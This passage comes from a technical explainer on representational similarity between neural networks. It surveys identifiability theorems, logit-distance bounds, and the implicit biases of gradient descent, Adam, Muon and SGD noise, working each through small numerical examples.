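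Roeder and colleagues also tested how nearly their theorem holds for networks trained in practice. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the best linear maps between two representations and scores 1 if one is an exact linear transformation of the other. In networks trained on image patches from CIFAR-10, the score rose during training and was higher with more data and with wider layers. They then compared four published sizes of GPT-2 at the last hidden layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers were much more alike than the earlier layers. This fits the theorem being the cause, since it covers only the last layer.

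*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) suggests that identifiability could explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This is plausible for networks that differ only in their seeds. It's harder to see how Roeder and colleagues' theorem would explain similarities between vision and language models, because they predict different things and so don't share an output distribution, which the theorem requires.

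### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained networks never have exactly the same output probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that networks with nearly equal probabilities can still have very different representations.

The proof's weak point is the logarithm in its second step. Suppose two models both give a photograph a 99.9% chance of showing a cat, but one gives "spaceship" a chance of one in a million and the other one in a billion. This difference barely changes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, because KL divergence weights each answer by its probability. But the two models' log-ratios of "cat" to "spaceship" differ by about 6.9, and the representations depend on those log-ratios.

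Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models with nearly identical outputs but dissimilar representations. In the first model, each input's representation points closer to its correct label's vector than to any other label's. The second model uses the same label vectors but shuffles which label gets which vector, and moves the inputs' representations to match. For suitable shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models assign more probability to the same answers, so their outputs converge while the inputs' representations stay the same. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the CCA score for the representations never rose above 0.001.

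If each training input has a single correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have representations that are not related by a linear map.

Something like this can happen in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose final representation had only two numbers, so it could be plotted. Images of each class formed a cluster, but the order of the clusters varied between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a CCA score of only 0.55. However, their output probabilities weren't close (the KL divergence was about 1.1), so they show equal performance with different representations rather than the theorem itself. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes. On a simpler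 artificial task, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar representations, which suggests that the worst cases may be rare in large models.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models' logits are close on average, their final representations must be close to linearly related. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model calculates its probabilities, and comparing them is a stricter test than KL divergence. A small KL divergence also guarantees similar representations in principle, if no answer ever has a probability below some floor τ, but the squared logit distance can then be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible answers, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

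The difference showed up in "student" networks trained to imitate a "teacher". On an artificial dataset, all the students classified 99.9% of inputs correctly, but the CCA score with the teacher was 0.58 for students that minimised the KL divergence and 0.999 for those that matched the logits. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, the students trained with KL divergence had an accuracy of 48.0% and a CCA score of 0.52, while those that matched the logits had an accuracy of 49.3% and a CCA score of 0.76.

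Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which behaves like the KL divergence, so low loss alone doesn't guarantee linearly related representations, even in the models that Roeder and colleagues' theorem covers. If real language models do have linearly related representations, then either their outputs agree more closely than low loss requires, or training avoids solutions with badly matched representations for some other reason.

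### The freedom that remains

Much of the apparent conflict between the elephant result and the identifiability theorem comes from different definitions of "the same representation". A in the theorem, like Q in the linear network, can be any invertible matrix. Roeder and colleagues treat representations that differ by such a matrix as equivalent, but Braun and colleagues compare similarity matrices, which change unless A or Q is a rotation or reflection.

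The two standards can give very different scores. If the worked example also includes the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the average activation is zero, and comparing the solutions with Q = identity and Q = diag(10, 0.1) gives a CCA of exactly 1 and a CKA of about 0.71. In a hundred dimensions, stretching a single direction far enough would lower CKA to about 0.1 while CCA stayed at 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until it specifies which differences it ignores. Ignoring every linear difference can make the claim nearly trivial on a small set of inputs, the problem Kornblith and colleagues had raised.

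A hidden layer in the linear network can carry information that the output ignores, so two solutions may not be linear transformations of each other. In the other setting, the diversity condition rules this out by ensuring that every direction in the final representation affects the probability of some answer.

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends it to them by adding an assumption about the layers that follow. If those later layers never stretch or shrink local distances by more than a factor of 1 + L, and both runs produce the same outputs, then the two representations match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error at most proportional to √(2L + L²). When the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. In the worked example, W₂ =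 diag(0.1, 10) changes distances by up to a factor of 10, so L is 9 and the square root is about 10, and the bound allows large differences.

It is difficult to check directly whether trained networks satisfy this assumption. Nelson and colleagues point out that many common regularisation techniques push networks toward preserving distances. If so, distance preservation would be partly due to the architecture or to explicit penalties such as weight decay, rather than to the optimizer.

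They also measured how closely different kinds of map align the representations of two separately trained networks. The errors below are averages, given as fractions of the representation space's diameter.

| Pair of networks | Reordering neurons | Rotation and uniform scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

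Most of the improvement comes from allowing rotations, and allowing arbitrary stretches as well helps only a little more. For a language model like Pythia, equal outputs would permit any invertible linear map between the final representations, including stretches as extreme as diag(10, 0.1). If runs differed by stretches that extreme, a rotation would align them much worse than a general linear map does. These results come from single pairs of models and the match is far from perfect, but something seems to keep the runs closer together than the identifiability theorem requires.

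In at least one simple case, that something is the training procedure. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses a linear autoencoder, a linear network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its final layer can undo any invertible map that the earlier layer applies, as W₂ undoes Q in the worked example, so the loss is the same for every such map. The paper proves that the training procedure determines which map the network learns, and therefore whether the distances between representations agree from one run to the next. Experiments on these autoencoders confirmed the main predictions, but results from trained networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of them.

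## How does gradient descent choose among solutions that fit equally well?

### Two weights and one training example

The effect of the training procedure is easiest to see in a model with two weights and one training example. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and must return 5 for the input (1, 2). Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, so the solutions form a line.

The squared loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² has gradient 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)·(1, 2), which is always a multiple of the input (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself.

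Every other solution has the form (1, 2) + k(2, −1). Because (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), its squared length is 5 + 5k², which is smallest when k = 0. So gradient descent ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the length of the weight vector), even though the loss contains no term for length.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument for linear models with fewer examples than weights. The gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so training can only add weighted sums of the inputs to the starting weights. Any two solutions differ by a vector at right angles to every input. By Pythagoras' theorem, gradient descent therefore reaches the solution closest to the starting weights. The step size and the choice of batches don't affect which solution it reaches, provided training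 converges to one.

The starting point affects which solution gradient descent reaches. The point (1, 0) equals 0.2(1, 2) + 0.4(2, −1), and gradient descent can change only the multiple of (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2) + 0.4(2, −1) = (1.8, 1.6). In a linear model with a million weights and a thousand examples, gradient descent would likewise leave the random starting values unchanged along at least 999,000 directions.

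Changing the optimizer also changes the solution. Sign descent is a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. From (0, 0), both weights rise together until their shared value w satisfies 3w = 5, and training ends at (5/3, 5/3). This solution is longer than (1, 2), but its largest weight is smaller. Adam also ends there. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam and two related optimizers, started at zero, reach a solution with weights of equal size whenever one with the right signs exists.

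| Optimizer | Start | Solution | Output for the new input (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) | 2 |
| Sign descent | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 0) | (2.33, 1.33) | 3.33 |

All four solutions fit the data perfectly, but each gives a different prediction for the new input. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which such a disagreement causes serious errors. One feature always equals the correct label, two features are always 1, and each remaining feature occurs in only one training example. Gradient descent makes no errors on new data, while the adaptive methods label every new example positive.

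Steepest descent generalises gradient descent by measuring the length of a step with any chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show that, with the squared loss, it does not always reach the solution closest to its start in that norm. In one of their examples, the solution depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the closest one.

### Why classification depends less on the start

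Now suppose the input (1, 2) has the label +1 instead of a target of 5. The model's score is s = w₁ + 2w₂, and any positive score classifies the input correctly. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), keeps falling as the score rises but never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted label.

Gradient descent from (1, 0) again adds multiples of (1, 2) and leaves the 0.4(2, −1) part unchanged. But the total added now grows without limit, so that part becomes negligible by comparison and the direction of the weights approaches that of (1, 2). The same happens from any other starting point.

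With many examples, the margin determines the direction. It is the smallest score among the training examples, counting a score on the wrong side as negative, divided by the norm of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some weights classify every example correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, from any start. The main idea of the proof is as follows:

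1. The loss goes to zero, so every score and the length of the weight vector go to infinity.
2. An example with a large score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to e⁻ˢ. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first contributes about 7 times as much. Once the weights are ten times as long, the scores are 100 and 120, and the first contributes about 485 million times as much.
3. Almost all later growth therefore comes from the examples with the smallest scores, known as support vectors. The starting weights become negligible, and the final direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.
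4. Having this form is exactly the condition that identifies the maximum-margin direction.

Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to that direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. In the example, we can solve gradient flow exactly if we replace the logistic loss with e⁻ˢ. If the weights start at (1, 0), the loss is about 0.0000002 at time one million, but the weights still point 7 degrees away from (1, 2), and at time one trillion they are still 4 degrees away. The starting point stops affecting the direction only in the limit, so it still has an effect when real training ends.

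A weaker form of the result holds for homogeneous networks, where multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), once gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, the direction of the weights converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem. A KKT point is the equivalent, in a constrained problem, of a point where the gradient is zero. It need not have the largest margin, even compared with nearby points, and different starting weights can lead to different KKT points. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks or transformers, because they have skip connections.

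### Which margin do Adam and Muon maximise?

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with an exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin measured in that norm, from any start. The corresponding rule fails for the squared loss. Sign descent is steepest descent in the max-norm, which is the size of the largest weight. On the input (1, 2), its weights approach the direction (1, 1), which gives the highest score (3) for weights no larger than 1. Gradient descent's weights approach the direction (1, 2), which gives the highest score for a weight vector of length 1.

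Idealised Muon makes all the singular values of its update equal. It uses the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with one training input, the matrix diag(2, 1). The maximum-margin weights are proportional to diag(2, 1) under the Euclidean norm and to the identity matrix under the spectral norm.

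*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended these results beyond linear models. If the learning rate decays fast enough and the direction of the weights converges, Adam reaches a KKT point of the max-norm margin problem. Idealised Muon reaches a KKT point of a margin problem based on the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix.

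These theorems are about simplified optimizers, and small practical details can change the result. In practice, Adam divides by √v + ε, where the tiny constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients become much smaller than ε, so Adam's update becomes proportional to an average of recent gradients. This explains why *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) found a Euclidean margin for Adam without momentum.

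Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated that with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, Adam's updates start to behave like gradient descent after a number of steps that grows as the square of log(1/ε). The classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin at that point. Improving the Euclidean margin by a given amount takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, which is far more when ε is small. The max-norm margin may therefore better describe the solution that Adam reaches in a run of ordinary length.

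In practice, Muon also includes a small ε and uses five matrix-polynomial steps that only approximately equalise the singular values. Wu and colleagues proved that, in linear classification, these two details together make Muon converge to the same Euclidean maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. This happens because the five steps do little more than multiply the gradient by a constant when it is tiny compared with ε. This result also describes only the limit, and Muon can behave quite differently while the gradients are larger. Adding weight decay makes the spectral norm matter again, this time as a constraint. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon with weight decay λ minimises the loss while keeping the spectral norm at or below 1/λ.

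Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin instead of the max-norm margin when it processes one example at a time.

The learning-rate schedule most directly affects whether separate runs agree. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied Adam with ε = 0 and a constant or slowly decaying learning rate. Old gradients fade from Adam's running average of squared gradients at a fixed rate. In a network with three or more layers and a constant learning rate, the gradients shrink so quickly that new ones add almost nothing to what remains of the old ones. The relative scaling that Adam applies to each weight's updates then freezes at values set by the large early gradients. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a different learning rate for each weight,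 and it maximises a margin specific to that run.

They proved that no ordinary norm describes the margin for all runs of a deep linear network under these conditions. In the narrowest such networks, changing only the starting weights moved the final direction continuously across a wide range. They also trained three-layer ReLU networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, their reference run had a larger margin than runs from four other seeds when all were measured using the reference run's weighting. So Adam can have a definite implicit bias and still reach different solutions from different seeds.

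### The size of the starting weights

The size of the starting weights affects how far training moves the hidden features. Take the network f(x) = w₂w₁x again, which must learn w₁w₂ = 1 to return its input. Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the starting weights determine where each run ends. Starting from (w₁, w₂) = (10, 0), training ends at about (10.0005, 0.1), and the hidden value w₁x barely changes, from 10x to 10.0005x. Starting from (0.1, 0), it ends at about (1.003, 0.998), and the hidden value grows about tenfold.

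The first case illustrates the "lazy" regime, in which a small relative change to the weights is enough to fit the data. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, describe how a network becomes lazy when its output starts at zero and a very large factor multiplies it. The network then behaves like its first-order approximation at the start:

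f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the weights, and the random initialization θ₀ determines its features, ∇f(x; θ₀). Gradient descent on the squared loss therefore converges to the solution nearest θ₀, as in the regression example.

Lazy networks can still have very similar representations. Each entry of a layer's similarity matrix is a sum over neurons. In a wide layer with independent random weights, the average per neuron is nearly the same for every seed, so two wide layers can have a CKA near 1 before any training. If training barely changes them, they will still match afterwards. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights produce that match for the given inputs, and gradient descent only preserves it. This may partly explain why Usama and Chang measured such high similarity between untrained language models.

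In the "rich" regime, training changes the hidden features substantially, and smaller starting weights usually lead to it. The starting size can then also change which function the network learns. Suppose each weight in the regression example is a difference of squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², with every u and v starting at α. The model can represent exactly the same functions as before, and w starts at (0, 0) whatever the value of α. But gradient flow on u and v now gives different solutions:

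| Starting size α | Solution (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |

Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm when the initial weights are large, but when they are tiny it ends up close to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute weights, and ignores the first input almost completely. Yun and colleagues proved that a wider class of linear networks has a similar transition. The solution that gradient descent selects therefore depends on how the architecture builds the function from its weights, even when the set of possible functions stays the same.

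### Does gradient descent prefer low rank?

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If a hidden layer's weight matrix has low rank, the layer's representations vary in only a few directions. A bias in gradient descent toward low rank would therefore limit how much separate runs could differ.

Researchers often study this through matrix factorization, in which gradient descent trains W = W₂W₁ to match a few known facts about a matrix. Suppose the top row is (1, 2), the bottom-left entry is 2, and the bottom-right entry is missing. Any number in the missing position fits the known entries. A 4 makes the second row twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1, while any other number gives rank 2.

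Researchers first proposed that gradient flow from tiny weights minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and often a good stand-in for rank. In this example, however, minimising the nuclear norm does not minimise rank. Filling the missing entry with 4 gives a matrix of rank 1 and nuclear norm 5, while filling it with 1 gives a matrix of rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. Vardi reports that later researchers refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture in general. Their theory and experiments indicated that gradient flow from infinitesimally small weights instead follows Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which increases the rank only when it can no longer improve the fit at the current rank. Here, that procedure would fill the missing entry with 4.

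It's much less clear that this preference carries over to nonlinear networks. Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow is not biased toward low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks trained on small datasets with the squared loss. Deep ReLU networks show some tendency toward low rank when trained with the logistic loss or with weight decay, though weight decay is an explicit penalty. Even for a single ReLU neuron trained with the squared loss, no nontrivial function of the weights is smallest at every solution that gradient flow reaches from zero. However, the solution's weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data, so an approximate preference for short solutions remains.

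The preference can also disappear with a different optimizer. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a linear network to map four numbers to four vectors. The numbers came in seven encodings, and one shared hidden layer connected all of them to seven separate output layers. They trained the network on 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and output layer.

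Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network's shared layer had a rank of about 4, the number of items in the task, and the network gave correct answers for the 35 combinations it had never seen. The simplified Muon network's shared layer had a much higher effective rank, and the network failed on the new combinations. Since the data and architecture were the same, the optimizer determined whether the network used one common code for the four numbers.

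That experiment equalised the singular values exactly and used no momentum, so it may exaggerate the difference for real Muon. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) also finds that Muon tends to even out the singular values in matrix problems, though its theorems apply only under restrictive local conditions. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), noise from small batches restores Muon's bias towards simple solutions, so the contrast with SGD probably depends on the batch size.

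### When does a preference make networks alike?

Gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions makes separate runs alike only if most starting points lead to the same solution. In deep linear networks with two classes, they do in the limit. Vardi reports that under gradient flow the whole network converges to the maximum-margin direction and every hidden weight matrix converges to rank 1. The first layer then projects each input onto a single direction, which must be the maximum-margin direction, and the other hidden layers can only rescale that projection. Every hidden layer in every run therefore ends up with the same similarity matrix, up to scale, although networks with many other similarity matrices could fit the data equally well.

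Small starting weights can do the same for linear regression networks. Gradient flow preserves the balance between neighbouring layers, so layers that both start near zero stay nearly balanced. If the data determine the product W₂W₁, a balanced solution has the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Braun and colleagues showed that all such solutions share one similarity matrix, so starting gradient descent from small weights rules out solutions like their elephant example.

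But small starting weights are not enough when two solutions are equally good by the optimizer's own standard. Suppose a training set contains only red circles and blue squares. Colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, shape is +1 for circles and −1 for squares, and the network has to output their common value. It computes

f = u₁v₁ · colour + u₂v₂ · shape

and each pair starts with u = v at some small positive value. Any positive products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ that add up to 1 fit the data, and with u = v they all have the same total of squared weights. Under gradient flow, the two products always grow by the same factor, so their starting ratio never changes. If the first product starts ten times as large as the second, they end at about 0.91 and 0.09, however small they were at the start.

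A run with another seed might start with the opposite ratio. The two runs would fit the training data equally well, and their hidden layers would have a CKA of exactly 1 on the training images. But given a red square, the first would output about 0.82 and the second about −0.82, because one relies mainly on colour and the other on shape.

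## Can SGD alone make two different networks' representations match?

Under gradient flow, two networks can end up different because their final weights depend on their initial weights. Over a long run, SGD's finite, noisy steps can remove that dependence. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that in one kind of linear network this makes the hidden representations match exactly, even if the two networks have different widths and depths and receive the data in different forms. The proof, which expands on a theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025), is the strongest theoretical case for the optimizer as a cause of similarity, but it depends on conditions that ordinary training often violates.

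### A linear network inside a larger one

The model is an "embedded" deep linear network:

f(x) = M_out W_D⋯W₂W₁ M_in x

Training changes only the W matrices. M_in and M_out are fixed, arbitrary invertible matrices that represent the parts of a larger network before and after the linear block.

Both networks have to predict the same labels, y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise that doesn't depend on x. Each network receives Zx instead of x, where Z is an invertible matrix that can differ between the networks. The two matrices represent two views of the same data, such as a photograph and a caption, under the optimistic assumption that neither view loses any information.

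The loss is lowest when M_out W_D⋯W₁ M_in Z = V. As in the linear networks discussed earlier, infinitely many weight settings satisfy this equation, and most pairs of them have different similarity matrices. The theorem applies to the solutions that also minimise a small penalty that SGD implicitly adds to the loss. If both networks reach such a solution and are wide enough to represent V, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

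### The penalty hidden in SGD

Let g be the gradient of the loss at parameters θ, and H the matrix of the loss's second derivatives there. One gradient descent step with learning rate η ends at θ − ηg, but gradient flow run for time η ends at about θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg, because the gradient changes along the way.

Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss removes the difference. The gradient of this extra term is (η/2)Hg, which over time η cancels the (η²/2)Hg. So gradient descent on the original loss behaves, to a good approximation, like gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on large gradients. For SGD, one averages the penalty over the random batches:

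F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) · E‖∇ℓ_batch(θ)‖²

Here ℓ_batch is the loss on one batch and E is the average over batches. The full gradient is zero on the solution manifold, but label noise leaves an error on each example, so the gradients of individual batches are nonzero. On the manifold, the penalty equals η/(4B) times the expected squared gradient for a single example, where B is the batch size.

When every batch contains the whole dataset, the penalty is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it can't favour any solution. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues tested this in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), using a linear network whose weights were still drifting after it had fitted the data. The drift stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent.

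The drift is easiest to see in the two-weight network, f(x) = w₂w₁x. If it learns the identity from labels with noise of variance 1, the expected squared gradient on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is 4(w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a residual version of this network with SGD in *Learning the identity*. Each run fell quickly onto the curve and then moved slowly along it to one of those two points. The hidden value is x at (1, 1) and −x at (−1, −1), and both give the same similarity matrix.

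### An example with two views

In this example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent and have variance 1. Each network has two hidden neurons and must output (x₁, x₂), and the noise in each label also has variance 1. Network A receives (x₁, x₂), so its Z is diag(1, 1). Network B receives (4x₁, x₂), so its Z is diag(4, 1).

Suppose the hidden representation is (c₁x₁, c₂x₂). The second layer then has to divide by c₁ and c₂. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the error reaching that layer and the layer's input, so its expected squared size is a product of two averages:

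- Second layer: 4 · 2 · (c₁² + c₂²)
- First layer: 4 · (z² + 1) · (1/c₁² + 1/c₂²)

The 2 is the total variance of the label noise and z² + 1 is the total variance of the network's input, with z = 1 for A and z = 4 for B. Stretching the input changes only this one number, which multiplies both coordinates equally. The sum is therefore smallest when c₁ and c₂ are equal, with c⁴ = (z² + 1)/2. For A this gives (x₁, x₂), and for B it gives about (1.71x₁, 1.71x₂). B's first layer has undone the stretch, and the two representations have a CKA of 1. (Allowing weights off the diagonal adds only rotations.)

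Weight decay leads B to a different solution. Its two weights for x₁ must multiply to 1/4, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 1/2. The hidden value is then ½ · 4x₁ = 2x₁, so B's representation is (2x₁, x₂). A's is still (x₁, x₂), and the CKA between them is 0.86.

| What network B minimises | Hidden representation | Squared gradient, layer 1 | Squared gradient, layer 2 | Sum of squared weights |
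|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD's penalty | (1.71x₁, 1.71x₂) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 3.78 |
| Weight decay | (2x₁, x₂) | 85 | 40 | 2.50 |

SGD's penalty balances the gradients of the two layers, while weight decay balances their weights.

### The proof for any depth

The general proof uses the same idea.

1. Take two neighbouring layers, W_i and W_{i+1}. Replacing them with AW_i and W_{i+1}A⁻¹ leaves the loss unchanged for every invertible matrix A.
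2. The gradients do change. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a, and dividing its outgoing weights by a, divides the gradient of the incoming weights by a and multiplies that of the outgoing weights by a. If the expected squared gradients were p and q, the penalty now contains p/a² + qa². This is smallest when a⁴ = p/q, which makes the two terms equal.
3. Applying the argument to mixtures of neurons as well gives a condition on whole matrices. If g_i is the gradient of W_i, then E[g_i g_iᵀ] = E[g_{i+1}ᵀ g_{i+1}].
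4. At the lowest loss, the only remaining error is the label noise, which is independent of the input. Each side of the condition therefore splits into an input part and a noise part, as in the example. Let P be the map from the input x, rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, to the hidden layer. Let Q be the map from the hidden layer to the output, multiplied by the square root of the noise covariance Σ_ε. The condition becomes PPᵀ = kQᵀQ for some number k.
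5. Because the network computes V, the product QP must equal √Σ_ε V √Σ_x, where Σ_x is the covariance of x. Together, these two equations determine P up to rotation and scale.

Z, M_in, M_out, the width, the depth and the layer number affect only the scale of P, so they can't affect CKA. Every layer matches every other because, in this solution, the first and last trainable layers do all the stretching, and the layers between them only rotate and rescale.

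The representation still depends on the data through V, Σ_x and Σ_ε. Arditi and colleagues worked out that, for the identity task with two layers, uneven noise makes the first layer stretch each direction by the fourth root of its noise variance. If the first label's noise had variance 16 and the second's had variance 1, both A and B would learn (2x₁, x₂) up to scale.

Width matters only if a network is too narrow, in which case it keeps only the directions with the largest singular values. In the example, a network with one hidden neuron would represent only one direction, and its alignment with A would be about 0.71.

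### Why gradient flow remembers the start

Gradient flow has no such penalty. In the two-weight network it kept w₁² − w₂² constant, and something similar holds for whole matrices. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. The two layers then change as follows:

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG  and  dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ changes at the rate −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₁GᵀW₂. W₂ᵀW₂ changes at the same rate, so the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ keeps its starting value throughout training.

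Suppose two copies of network A start with W₂ = 0, one with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and the other with W₁ = diag(1, 2). Gradient flow gives the first a hidden representation of about (2.06x₁, 1.27x₂) and the second about (1.27x₁, 2.06x₂). Both compute the identity exactly, but their CKA is only 0.67.

An SGD step of size η changes the difference by η²(g₂ᵀg₂ − g₁g₁ᵀ). The average change is zero only when the two layers' gradients balance, which is the condition in step 3 of the proof. When the second layer has larger gradients, its weights grow relative to the first layer's. This shrinks the hidden activations, which in turn shrinks the second layer's gradients until the two layers' gradients balance.

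Because η² is tiny, the drift can take a very long time to finish. Ziyin and Chuang point out that the order of two limits matters. Shrinking the step size to zero first gives gradient flow, whose result always depends on the initialization. The matching solution appears only if training at each step size, however small, runs long enough for the drift to finish.

### Weight decay and the other exceptions

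Ziyin and Chuang find that weight decay can also break the match. For the identity task with D layers, weight decay makes layer i represent the input as Z^((D−i)/D)x, so Z's effect fades gradually with depth. With ten layers, network B would stretch x₁ by a factor of 3.5 in the first layer and 1.15 in the ninth.

This exception matters less for networks that differ only in their seeds. Braun and colleagues' result on minimum weight-norm solutions implies that weight decay also leads two-layer linear networks to matching representations when they see the same view of the data. Either SGD's noise or weight decay would then be enough to remove the effect of the initial weights, but only SGD's noise also removes the effect of different views.

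Real training usually includes both. In the example, when the step size and the weight decay coefficient γ are small, the balance between them depends on r = γB/η. The ratio c₁/c₂ in network B is then the fourth root of (2 + r)/(2 + r/16):

| r | How much more B stretches x₁ than x₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 (no weight decay) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.88 |
| Weight decay only | 2.00 |

Many schedules cut the learning rate by a factor of 100 during training, which raises r by the same factor. The network may therefore move from the solution that SGD's noise favours early in training to the one that weight decay favours.

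Transforming the labels also breaks the match, although transforming the inputs does not. If network B had to output (4x₁, x₂) and its label noise were stretched in the same way, its hidden representation would be (4x₁, x₂) up to scale, and its CKA with A's would be 0.75. So this theorem, like Roeder and colleagues', is a poor explanation for similarity between vision and language models. Ziyin and Chuang noted that nobody had yet tested this prediction about labels.

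Training can also stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't at its lowest. At a saddle point, a linear network has learned only some of the directions in V. If B had learned x₁ but not yet x₂, its alignment with A would be about 0.71.

Features that appear in only one network's input cause a similar problem. If A's input includes an object's colour and A's labels depend on it, A has to represent colour. B can't represent colour if its input leaves it out, so no invertible Z connects the two views.

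The last exception comes from large step sizes. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, and training often increases the curvature until it stays near that limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. The largest curvature at the matching solution depends on Z. It is 4 for network A, about 17 for B, and about 424 for a network with Z = diag(100, 1), so the largest step size at which gradient descent could settle there falls from 0.5 to 0.12 and then to 0.005. With larger steps, the network has to end up elsewhere, and its representation may no longer match.

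### Does SGD actually reach these solutions?

The theorem describes the minimum of an approximate loss, and Ziyin and Chuang don't prove that SGD converges to it. The best evidence that SGD can reach this minimum comes from Arditi and colleagues, who trained two-layer linear residual networks on a 16-dimensional identity task with noisy labels. When the noise was equal in every direction, the first layer was close to a pure rotation or reflection after two million steps in all 16 seeds, as expected from the penalty. When the noise was uneven, the layer's singular values closely followed the fourth-root rule.

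The predictions were less accurate when the relevant covariance matrices didn't commute, which roughly means that they stretched space along different axes. Arditi and colleagues also found that the solution SGD reaches depends on the network's architecture and parametrisation. When they wrote each residual weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the network could still represent the same functions, but SGD drove the residual weights to zero, so the hidden layer copied the input. Residual networks with ReLU blocks showed a similar collapse.

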